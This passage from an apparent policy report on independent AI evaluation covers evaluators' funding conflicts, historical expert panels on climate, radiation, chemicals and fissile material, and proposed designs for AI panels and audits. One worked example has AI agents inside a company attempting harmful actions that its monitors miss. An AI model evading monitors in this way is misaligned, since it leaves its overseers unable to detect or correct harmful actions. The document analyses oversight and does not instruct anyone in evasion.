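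Anthropic said that it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that it was awkward to make both points in one announcement. Anthropic added that there was no settled system for funding evaluations and that it remained responsible for the safety of its models. It also argued that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would improve the testing.

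Urgency is a fair reason to begin before anyone has built a better system, and Anthropic was also arranging for METR to take part with its own money. But urgency is a weaker reason for choosing a partner with so much other business at stake, since a consultancy that sold nothing else to Anthropic would have had one conflict of interest instead of two.

Other evaluators depend on AI companies for revenue. LMArena, which ranks AI models by asking users to compare the models' answers, also sells evaluation services to the companies that make them. LMArena (2026) reported that these services had reached annualized revenue of more than $30 million by December 2025, less than four months after launch. A panel that cites such rankings should mention who the evaluator's customers are.

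Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to ask what happens after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Accenture would survive losing one contract more easily than a small nonprofit would, but it also has more business with Anthropic to protect.

### A few philanthropies

Research on AI risk that takes no company money depends heavily on a few philanthropies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose biggest funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*, and at least $34.6 million in total since March 2025. It is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI, and, as Open Philanthropy, it funded the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise on disagreement about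 AI risk.

A minister might therefore read Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, a forecast from the institute and an article in Transformer, and conclude that three unconnected organisations agree. The organisations do different work, and each may be right. But a foundation that worries about catastrophic AI will tend to fund people who study it, so the organisations' agreement about which subjects matter is weaker evidence than it looks.

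The foundation also has personal and financial links to Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes put that stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would have been worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

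In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass used these links to accuse METR of a conflict of interest, in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund foundations that support METR, and that the same money pays for alarming journalism about AI. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claims without checking them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

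Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, received $3.7 million from Coefficient Giving in two awards. It says that donors do not control its reporting.

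These replies deal with only part of the problem. A foundation that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, even if no individual profits. However, Bass's argument about METR also depends on this money reaching METR in amounts large enough to matter. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. The list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so it cannot settle the question. METR could probably settle it by publishing the amounts it receives.

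These donors' shares might make them want mild reports about Anthropic, but their beliefs might make them want alarming reports about AI. Neither motive has stopped grantees from publishing inconvenient results. Someone trying to spread alarm about AI would hardly have wanted the Forecasting Research Institute to publish its sceptics' very low estimates of catastrophe, or METR to publish its finding that programmers overestimated how much AI helped them.

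If the foundation influenced the findings, it more plausibly did so through the choice of experts than by changing the text, since its staff helped to find the "concerned" experts for the 2023 exercise.

This dependence may deepen as Anthropic's staff become richer. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer calculated that at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever granted. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic later promised 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which might make large donations to nonprofits.

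METR's rules would bar it from accepting gifts that Anthropic's employees direct. Other nonprofits may find such gifts hard to refuse, as may a new expert panel looking for its first grant. If much of the field accepts them, governments will struggle to find specialists on AI risk with no financial ties to Anthropic.

### Which safeguards work?

The best evidence supports not letting organisations choose their own assessors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different system, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. These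 auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The researchers introduced these changes together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Auditing AI would also be harder. An inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would act against its users' interests. Qualified assessors are also scarce, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Even so, a public body or an independent fund could at least decide which organisation assesses which company. Government licensing alone would not be enough, because a company could still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator.

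There is less direct evidence for pooled funding, which was one part of the Gujarat system. The Health Effects Institute is a long-running example of how it can work, but its sponsors wanted different answers, while four AI companies paying into a common fund might all want a reassuring one. A pool for AI would be more convincing if it included governments or insurers, who would bear some of the losses from a disaster. Donors should also commit their money for several years, so that they cannot withdraw it in response to a single report.

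The case for recusal, where members with a conflict of interest step aside, is modest. Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, 2006). Excluding members with conflicts would have made most votes less favourable to the drugs, but would not have reversed any result. Recusal also works badly when most of the experts share the same conflict. An AI panel that excluded everyone with a grant from Coefficient Giving could lose much of its expertise on catastrophic risk.

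Disclosure can backfire if a panel relies on it alone. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

Publishing donation amounts is still worthwhile because it lets outsiders check whether the other safeguards are real. A list of twenty donors doesn't show whether one of them gave 90% of the money. Epoch AI lists the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more, so anyone can see how much it depends on Coefficient Giving. METR could do the same for its $71 million and add an estimate of what its free tokens would have cost.

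## Do governments act on such reports, and do the panels last?

Governments act on the work of non-governmental panels, but usually slowly and through an official body. Most countries follow a radiation protection commission that no government appoints. Governments asked for the body that became the IPCC less than a year after a small expert group on climate science was formed. Respected scientists ran all four panels in the table, so expertise alone can't explain why their outcomes differed.

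| Panel | What it offered governments | What governments did | What became of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (1986) | Limits on the pace and extent of warming | Created the IPCC, and agreed on a two-degree limit about twenty years later | Held its last meeting in 1990 |
| International Commission on Radiological Protection (1928) | Principles and dose limits | Mostly wrote them into law | Still issues recommendations |
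| International Panel on Chemical Pollution (2008) | The case for an official panel on chemicals | Created one in 2025 | Remained a separate network of scientists |
| International Panel on Fissile Materials (2006) | Yearly estimates of nuclear stocks, and technical work for a treaty | Have not concluded the treaty | Still publishes |

### The climate group that governments replaced

In October 1985, scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, agreed that the first half of the next century would bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. They spoke for themselves, not for their governments. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes how the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions then set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986. Each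 organisation nominated two experts. Two of the three sponsors were UN agencies, but no government chose the members or approved their findings.

The group had no budget, and Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and one of its six members, later said that it had "no money and no muscle". Another member, Gordon Goodman, got a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which paid for two workshops in the autumn of 1987. Many of the group's members were too busy to have much influence on the workshops. The second, in Bellagio, Italy, proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and set a maximum rate of sea-level rise of between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade.

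Agrawala criticises these targets, arguing that ecosystems and economies differ too much for scientists to justify one threshold for all of them. He also argues that deciding how much climate change is tolerable is a value judgement, which scientists had no special qualification to make. A panel that offers governments a clear number will often face this second objection, because evidence alone rarely determines what the number should be.

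The World Meteorological Organization's executive council had asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" by June 1987, about three months before the first workshop, so alarm at the group's targets cannot be why governments replaced it. The idea came from the United States, where government agencies were arguing about how to respond to Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP. Tolba had just helped to negotiate a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted another on climate, and he had written to the US secretary of state to press for action.

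The American agencies wanted different things, and an intergovernmental assessment gave each of them something. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Agrawala suspects that rivalry was a motive, because the department was running its own climate assessment and competing with the Villach organisers for the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies, so further study suited it. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a treaty, but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first. American officials also wanted to prevent Tolba from controlling climate policy as he had controlled the ozone talks.

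In *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, Hecht and Tirpak, two officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, credit the alliance between their agency and the State Department with helping to establish the IPCC. The two agencies had learned to work together through their work on the ozone layer. Hecht was an insider, since he and his colleagues at the National Climate Program Office had produced one early design for the panel.

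There were also better reasons to involve governments. In *Origin and Design*, Skodvin recounts a conversation in which the climate scientist Stephen Schneider doubted that another assessment would be worth the effort. Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part. With only six members, the advisory group could not solve that problem. It did not have to report even to its sponsors' governing bodies, and one observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations. Officials who would have to carry out any climate policy knew little about its work. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the group had plenty of credibility but little salience or legitimacy.

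The new design helped diplomacy. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the UN climate convention, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many government officials and made them more willing to negotiate. In June 1992, less than four years after the panel's first session, 154 nations signed the convention. But governments could also use the IPCC to delay action. The United States chaired the first working group on policy responses and, according to research that Skodvin cites, used the position to argue that further action was not urgent.

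The advisory group's ideas lasted longer than the group did. In 1990 the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) published the group's work in four volumes, just as the IPCC's first assessment was attracting far more attention. Rijsberman and Swart (1990) edited one of the volumes, *Targets and indicators of climatic change*, which its publisher now calls the key source of the two-degree target in international climate policy. Governments could not remove any text from the executive summary, which, according to SEI, the contributors and several outside reviewers wrote at a three-day workshop in Rotterdam where they also agreed on the targets.

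SEI has an interest in that claim, and the economist William Nordhaus had discussed two degrees of warming in the 1970s. But Skeptical Science's *Two degrees* reports that the idea began to appear in mainstream politics soon after the volume came out. Governments formally adopted the limit at UN talks in Cancún in 2010. They did not take up the volume's warning that warming of more than 1°C might cause rapid and unpredictable damage to ecosystems, and politicians largely forgot the doubts about whether two degrees was safe.

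People disagree about whether the group was worth having. The International Science Council, the successor to one of its sponsors, regards it as a forerunner of the IPCC. *Our impact*, from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaigning organisation, suggests that the group's main achievement may have been to lend official backing. Agrawala thinks that, with hindsight, governments could have skipped it and created an intergovernmental panel straight after Villach. That might have saved a year or two, but the IPCC does not recommend policies, so somebody else would have had to propose a limit on warming.

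### How radiation limits become law

Radiologists founded the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) at their second international congress in 1928. They had good reason to want its advice, because X-rays had injured and killed many early practitioners. The ICRP is still a commission of that congress, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *International Guidance, Legislation and Regulations*.

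The ICRP's members recommend limits on the radiation that workers and the public receive, and principles for keeping doses low. An older account, *The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, explains that they leave the detailed rules to national authorities. A regulator in a small country can therefore write rules that fit its own hospitals and power stations without having to work out a safe dose from scratch.

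The ICRP states that legislation in most countries adheres closely to its recommendations, and European law supports that claim. In 1990 the commission's Publication 60 cut the recommended limit on workers' radiation dose from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. The European Union based a directive on Publication 60 in May 1996. Member states then had until 13 May 2000 to change their laws, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Euratom basic safety standards*. Workers might therefore have waited ten years for the lower limit to become law, but after that their employers had to obey it.

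International organisations can speed up adoption by preparing for new recommendations in advance. An early OECD decision let a committee of its nuclear agency revise radiation norms in light of new ICRP recommendations, so governments did not have to negotiate a new agreement every time the science changed. The International Atomic Energy Agency also draws on the ICRP for its safety standards, which many countries outside Europe use.

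Governments don't have to follow even the most successful non-governmental panel, and such a panel can miss its chance by publishing at the wrong time. The United States did not implement Publication 60, for a reason that had little to do with the science. American officials had recently completed a long revision of their own rules and did not want to reopen them (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019). In May 2009 they were still considering whether to adopt Publication 103, the commission's next full set of recommendations, and studying whether the change would be cost-effective. American rules still allow most radiation workers 50 millisieverts a year.

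The ICRP's position also depends on a government-backed body, the UN committee on atomic radiation, which supplies much of the science by estimating how radiation affects people. The ICRP, which is non-governmental, uses such evidence to make the value judgements needed to recommend limits. Both government-backed reports on AI decline to recommend policies, which leaves a similar gap for a non-governmental body to fill.

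Critics have long objected that the commission elects its own new members. The epidemiologist and anti-nuclear campaigner Rosalie Bertell called it self-perpetuating. If members pick successors who share their assumptions, an outsider who thinks the limits are too lax may never get a vote. Many members have also worked for nuclear institutions or regulators, which use the recommendations. This is a serious weakness in a body that decides how much risk workers should bear, because technical expertise does not entitle anyone to settle that question for others. This weakness has done little to stop governments from adopting the limits. National authorities may care more about having a common standard than about how the commission chooses its members, particularly if changing the standard would be expensive.

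### Who created the official panel on chemicals?

The International Panel on Chemical Pollution (IPCP), which began as a network of academic scientists, instead campaigned for governments to create a panel of their own. Scheringer (2008) reported in *Das International Panel on Chemical Pollution (IPCP)* that scientists in 34 countries supported it while its founders were still setting it up. They wanted more international cooperation on pollution, where separate treaties deal with mercury, hazardous waste, persistent pollutants and trade in dangerous chemicals.

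Its most useful work came a decade later. *Strengthening the Science-Policy Interface in International Chemicals Governance* (Wang, Summerson and colleagues, 2019), published after a workshop in Geneva in November 2018, mapped the existing sources of scientific advice and the gaps between them. UNEP circulated the IPCP's workshop report for the March 2019 session of the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN member states discuss environmental policy. At that session, governments asked UNEP to assess the options for strengthening scientific advice on chemicals and waste. The resulting report reviewed the bodies that already gave such advice, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

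The campaign became more public in February 2021, when IPCP scientists called in the journal *Science* for a global body on chemicals and waste, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *IPCP calls for global science-policy body on chemicals* (2021). Co-author Rainer Lohmann argued in the University of Rhode Island's *Scientists call for a global science panel* (2021) that pollutants cross borders, so countries need to assess them together. In March the IPCP invited others to sign a statement of support, according to PFAS Central's *Developing a global science-policy body on chemicals and waste* (2021). The Assembly agreed a year later to create a panel, and governments formally established it on 20 June 2025.

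The timing suggests that the IPCP influenced the decision, but many others were also calling for a panel. In 2005, before the IPCP existed, the Swedish ambassador Viveka Bohn pointed to the lack of scientific advice. *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)* (2025) also credits the Royal Society of Chemistry and Robert Watson, a former IPCC chair who presented a report on the options in 2020. Its two authors represented the society in the negotiations, so they may overrate its role. The society's *The world needs an intergovernmental panel on chemicals and waste management* was part of a separate campaign for a panel. IPEN, another network of campaigners, says in *Science-Policy Panel* that it contributed from the start of the deliberations.

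Governments funded the negotiations, which took three years. UNEP's *Funding partners* lists twelve countries and the European Union as donors. The IPCP probably deserves most credit for arguing in detail that something was missing. Diplomats who already favoured a new panel could use the IPCP's analysis, but nobody can show that they would have failed without it.

The scientists had run a non-governmental panel for more than ten years and knew its freedoms and limits well, yet they asked for an official body like the IPCC. The Royal Society of Chemistry found that the scientists it consulted overwhelmingly favoured the same model. They evidently thought governments would pay more attention to a panel they had joined.

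The official panel made a poor start. More than 700 people, including delegates from 127 member governments, attended its first plenary session in Geneva in February 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) records that delegates elected a chair and most of a bureau, but had settled only 12 of the 50 draft rules of procedure by Friday. Without the full set, they could not adopt an agenda.

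Some of the disputes were minor, such as whether a foreign minister had to sign delegates' credentials. Others affected the panel's independence, such as whether the public could watch meetings and how easily outside organisations could take part. Colombia proposed using the Environment Assembly's rules for the rest of the session, but Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, opposed this, as did Russia, Brazil and others. Delegates also failed to set up a trust fund, partly because some feared that donors would attach conditions to their money. The meeting ended with no date for the next session.

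The week in Geneva produced no scientific work. The panel's founding document requires it to be scientifically independent, but government representatives control its programme, and a determined group of them can delay it. If the IPCP had dissolved itself in 2025 because the official panel it wanted had been created, chemicals policy would have lost a working network of scientists and been left with a panel that could not yet function.

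### The fissile panel after MacArthur

The International Panel on Fissile Materials lost its founding donor after the MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would leave the nuclear field, where it had been one of the largest philanthropic funders. Non-governmental work can be vulnerable to such decisions because a foundation's board can stop funding a subject even when the danger hasn't changed.

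The panel was still publishing in 2026, twenty years after its launch, when it issued new estimates of the world's uranium and plutonium. Its modest costs probably helped, as did staff support from Princeton University. A yearly inventory is also easier to keep going than a large one-off assessment, because researchers can update last year's figures and colleagues elsewhere come to rely on the figures. For instance, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute prints the panel's national estimates in its yearbook.

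The panel's influence on governments is harder to find. Its members have worked for years on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, including how inspectors could verify it. The obvious place to negotiate the treaty is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. The conference agreed on a mandate for talks in 1995 but has never concluded them. Pakistan has blocked negotiations, in part because it objects to a treaty that would leave existing stocks alone. That objection concerns Pakistan's security, so better estimates could not remove it.

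### Why the outcomes differed

The ICRP's influence seems to have depended most on official bodies being ready to adopt its work. Regulators needed a dose limit, the commission supplied one, and European and international organisations had procedures for turning it into rules. The fissile panel had good data and technical proposals, but the main forum for negotiating a treaty was a conference that any member could block.

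The scale of the economic effects also mattered. A lower dose limit affects hospitals, mines and nuclear plants, while cutting greenhouse gas emissions affects almost every part of an economy. Agrawala argues that, with so much at stake, any climate policy needed widespread government support, which experts speaking for themselves could not supply. Advanced AI looks more like climate in this respect, because limits on it could affect economic growth and military power. Governments might therefore welcome a non-governmental panel's technical standard for reporting incidents, for example, but insist on their own assessment before agreeing to stop companies from training a certain kind of model.

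Funding explains whether a panel survives better than it explains whether the panel has influence. The advisory group, which depended on a single grant for its main workshops, disappeared. The fissile panel survived the loss of its founding donor, but its survival did not bring the treaty any closer. A government sponsor can provide both money and attention, though it may want control in return.

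Four cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed. The ICRP also had a head start of decades because it began before governments had nuclear programmes to defend.

Whether absorption into an official body counts as success depends on what the panel was for. If the advisory group was meant to get governments to take climate change seriously, the IPCC did that far more effectively than six experts with no budget could have. But the IPCC did not tell governments what limit to set, so that work was left undone if it was the group's purpose. The best outcome is probably for the official panel to take over the general assessment while an independent group keeps publishing the recommendations and comparisons that governments dislike. That requires donors to keep funding the independent group after the apparent victory, when many will be tempted to move on.

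### What governments have done with outside assessments of AI

The time horizons measured by METR, a small nonprofit, are the nearest equivalent in AI to the fissile panel's inventory, and they provide some of the most important numbers in both government-backed reports. Bengio and colleagues' statement about half-hour programming tasks relies on METR's measurements, as do the UN panel's figures for how quickly the tasks AI can complete are getting longer. The UN panel also relied heavily on METR's investigation for its brief on the Hugging Face incident.

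This uptake is quick by the standards of radiation or climate, but it is limited, because printing a chart in an official report doesn't change any law. METR's series is also more fragile than a list of plutonium stocks, because METR's researchers have to keep devising harder tasks as AI systems improve. If they fall behind, governments will lose a measurement that both reports rely on.

Illinois and California both passed laws on AI audits in 2026. A state can enforce a legal duty to be audited, even after a company's managers change their minds. Such a duty also gives auditors steadier work than contracts that companies can cancel at will. Congress could override state laws, however. How much the public learns from an audit depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether anyone outside the company can read the result. The pollution audits in Gujarat improved after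 the researchers and the regulator stopped factories from choosing their own auditors.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is only a promise. President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

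Promises can still have effects. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four embedded assessors seven weeks later, and those assessors will see material that outsiders could not otherwise examine. But the AI Safety Index recorded that developers have already retreated from earlier promises, so a minister who wants outside assessment to continue in five years should rely much more on laws than on the accord.

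Auditors also lack an agreed measure of acceptable risk from AI. An inspector can compare a hospital's records with a dose limit that the ICRP recommended, but an AI company largely writes its own safety framework. An auditor can check whether the company followed that framework, but a company with an undemanding one could pass easily. A non-governmental panel could recommend what the frameworks should contain, and legislators could then refer to its recommendations, as the OECD did with the ICRP's. The recommendations would have to be specific enough for an auditor to check whether a company's framework met them.

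### Official bodies are fragile too

Governments can change or abandon the bodies they create. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus, and the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, nearly forty years after American officials had done more than anyone to make that panel intergovernmental.

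The UN's AI panel, which the United States opposed, is younger and less secure. Its members' terms end in 2029, and it relies on voluntary donations. Member states could let it decline without voting to close it, by nominating weaker candidates or giving less money.

The International AI Safety Report depends heavily on Britain because most of its secretariat works at the British institute. A future government could disrupt the report by giving those staff other work. Bengio would then need a new host before the next edition, much as the fissile panel had to manage without MacArthur's support.

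## What kinds of independent AI panel have been proposed?

The five main proposals differ mostly in their weaknesses, and none would give experts both inside access to AI companies and full independence from companies and governments. A scientific society would be independent of governments but not of the AI industry. Professional auditors would see companies' records, but the public might read only a shortened version of their findings.

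### A scientific society

Bommasani divides the scientific work behind good policy into producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. Universities and companies already produce evidence, and he considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis. He wrote before the UN panel existed and could find no established process for reaching consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to start one.

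The conference is large enough for such a process. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. Bommasani argues that a process that convinced this many AI scientists would probably convince policymakers too.

He suggests that NeurIPS test the idea with some cheap pilots. A standing working group of prominent researchers and policy specialists would hold year-round discussions and present its conclusions at a special session of the conference. A new paper track would invite surveys of scientists' views and analyses of why studies conflict. The conference could also stage debates on disputed subjects and survey researchers before and after the event. If the pilots went badly, NeurIPS could drop the idea.

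Bommasani's examples of suitable questions are fairly technical. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what that is. A working group could judge which tests measure what they are meant to, and what they cost to run. It could also consider the thresholds that determine which models a law covers. The Biden administration set its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and others would accept it only alongside more direct measures of danger.

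Bommasani would take much of the process from the IPCC. He admires its open call for nominations, its selection of authors for expertise and for balance between regions and disciplines, its declarations of interests at the outset, and its fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. His pilots leave out government approval, so no delegation could delete a chart, as several did in Berlin, but no government would have accepted the findings in advance.

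The AI industry is a bigger problem for this design than governments are. Bommasani acknowledges that many NeurIPS attendees come from industry, that the conference's leadership has industry ties, and that it depends extensively on industry money. He thinks the organisers could manage this much as they manage conflicts of interest in peer review. That comparison is weak because organisers can reassign a paper if a reviewer has ties to its author, but a threshold for regulating frontier developers affects everyone those companies employ or fund. NeurIPS could keep company employees out of the working group and let them comment on drafts, as the International AI Safety Report does. It would still need money from outside the industry, and Bommasani does not say who would pay or how the group would get non-public information.

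He expects many researchers to object that policy is none of the conference's business. He replies that NeurIPS already invites papers on regulation, and that the group would address only questions that depend on scientific expertise, not broad ones such as whether to regulate AI at all. That limit may be hard to keep. Even a technical-sounding choice such as a compute threshold determines which companies have to obey a law, and a company just above the threshold would have a strong incentive to call the choice political.

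The design is least promising for assessing catastrophic risk. Bommasani concedes that seeking consensus led the IPCC to favour outcomes it could quantify, possibly at the expense of extreme ones, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A NeurIPS group might therefore agree on which hacking test to trust but say almost nothing about loss of control. The surveys could partly make up for this if the conference published the full range of answers.

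### Separate reports for separate purposes

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, doubt that one process can do everything, because including every government makes a report slower and covering every subject makes it less focused. They argue for complementary assessments. Governments would be closely involved in a broad UN report, while independent scientists would write a narrower, faster one about advanced AI.

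The two official reports now divide the subject roughly this way, but they are more alike than they were meant to be under the plan. Scientists control the text of both, and some experts have worked on both.

Bommasani warns that parallel efforts can do harm when the aim is consensus, because they split the scientists who are supposed to agree. This conflicts with the view of Pouget and colleagues. The disagreement matters less for gathering evidence, where separate groups can catch each other's mistakes, than for announcing a scientific consensus, where a minister could pick whichever group's version is more convenient.

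Separate reports work as a check only if different people write them, and there are few specialists. Each report also needs its own staff and money. A third report, from a non-governmental panel, would be most useful if few of its members had worked on the other two.

### More government involvement

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) take the opposite view from Bommasani. They argue that governments need a larger part in the process because states ignore assessments they did not help to make.

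The history of climate advice supports Morse and colleagues, since governments soon replaced the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases with a panel of their own. The radiation commission is the best counterexample, but restrictions on training AI models would probably cost countries far more than its dose limits do. Their argument is therefore more persuasive for decisions about such restrictions.

Whether such a panel could still be candid would depend on its rules for voting and membership. If all members have to agree, governments can delete findings, as they did in Berlin. If a majority can decide, no single government can force a deletion, but any government that is outvoted, including the US government, can ignore the report. That would undermine the purpose of involving governments, which was to win them over.

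Membership involves a similar choice. A panel open to every government can stall over its own rules, as the UN's chemicals panel did. A small club of countries with frontier developers would probably move faster, but it would exclude most of the people an accident could harm. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Those countries would have good reason to distrust a report from a panel that excluded them.

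One compromise would let governments choose the questions and the timetable but not the answers, much as in the American study of nuclear winter. Governments could also pass laws requiring companies to open their records, which no university can do. Only a few governments can easily apply such laws to frontier developers, so the panel could lose most of this advantage if one or two of them did not take part.

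### Professional audits of companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of auditors instead of a panel. Auditors would check whether the most advanced AI companies' claims about safety and security are true, and judge the companies' practices against relevant standards. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

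The auditors would examine whole companies, including models that only employees use. They would need training records, records of how a company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

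| Level | What it means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about particular systems | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
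| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which began nine months later, looks closer to Level 2 than to Level 1, because METR has broad access and can study the company's practices as well as its models. But even a Level 2 audit cannot rule out that a company has seriously misled its auditors, and a minister who read only that the company had "passed" might easily miss this.

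An audit's findings would also be conditional. If the auditors assumed that a company's agents cannot reach the open internet, any conclusion based on that assumption should lapse automatically when the company gives the agents access. This handles outdated evidence better than a faster annual report, because readers learn that a finding has expired without waiting for the next edition. It works only if somebody watches for such changes, so Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring between the deeper reviews.

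To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. People moving between auditing and the AI industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Governments would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards, so they would still have some influence over the system.

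It is less settled who should pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own, the arrangement that led to many false readings in Gujarat. Until an alternative is adopted, the profession could develop with that conflict of interest built in. Some of the paper's contributors also work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to carry out the audits. They know the practical problems better than most people, but they have an interest in the demand for audits.

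Directors and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, but everyone else might get only a summary or a redacted version. This would protect security secrets but leave an outside panel with roughly the same limited access to information it has now. However, summaries with a standard structure and a stated level of assurance would be much easier to compare than today's assorted reports.

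Audits would give an expert panel better evidence, but they would not replace the panel, because someone would still have to judge whether the industry as a whole is becoming more dangerous.

### A body that compares risk models

In their September 2026 paper on risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues discuss a central body that would compare models of AI risk built by independent teams. Each model lays out the steps from a cause to a harm, with a probability for each step. Climate scientists already do something similar when separate groups run their models on the same emissions scenarios and study why the results differ.

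Such a comparison could help. Suppose two teams estimate the chance that AI agents inside a company will cause serious harm in a given year. Each team multiplies together the chances that agents attempt something harmful, that the company's monitors miss it, and that serious harm follows.

| | Agents attempt it | Monitors miss it | Serious harm follows | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
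| Team B | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |

The teams' overall estimates differ by a factor of 50. Their estimates of how often agents misbehave differ by a factor of 5, and their estimates of what agents could do afterwards differ by a factor of 10. A survey of experts would show only the overall gap. The teams agree about the monitors, so more research on monitoring would do little to settle their dispute. Tests of what agents can do once they have escaped notice would help much more.

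The teams might still disagree after the comparison, just as the forecasters did after long debate, but a minister would at least know what the teams disagreed about.

Agreement between the models would still be hard to interpret. Both teams might have taken the 20% from the same METR report, so their agreement would rest on a single piece of evidence. Both might also have left out the route by which a disaster eventually happens, and comparing the models wouldn't reveal the omission. AI risk modellers also have no past catastrophes to check their work against, whereas climate modellers can test theirs against a century of measured temperatures.

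The central body would have considerable power because it would choose the scenarios every team had to model. If one foundation paid for both the body and most of the teams, the foundation's view of which dangers matter could influence all the results. The body would also need the companies' help to fill in the numbers.

### How the designs compare

The table compares the five designs. Where an entry includes "probably", it is an inference from how the design would work.

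| Design | Who appoints the experts? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who gets the report? | Failure it repairs | Failure it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
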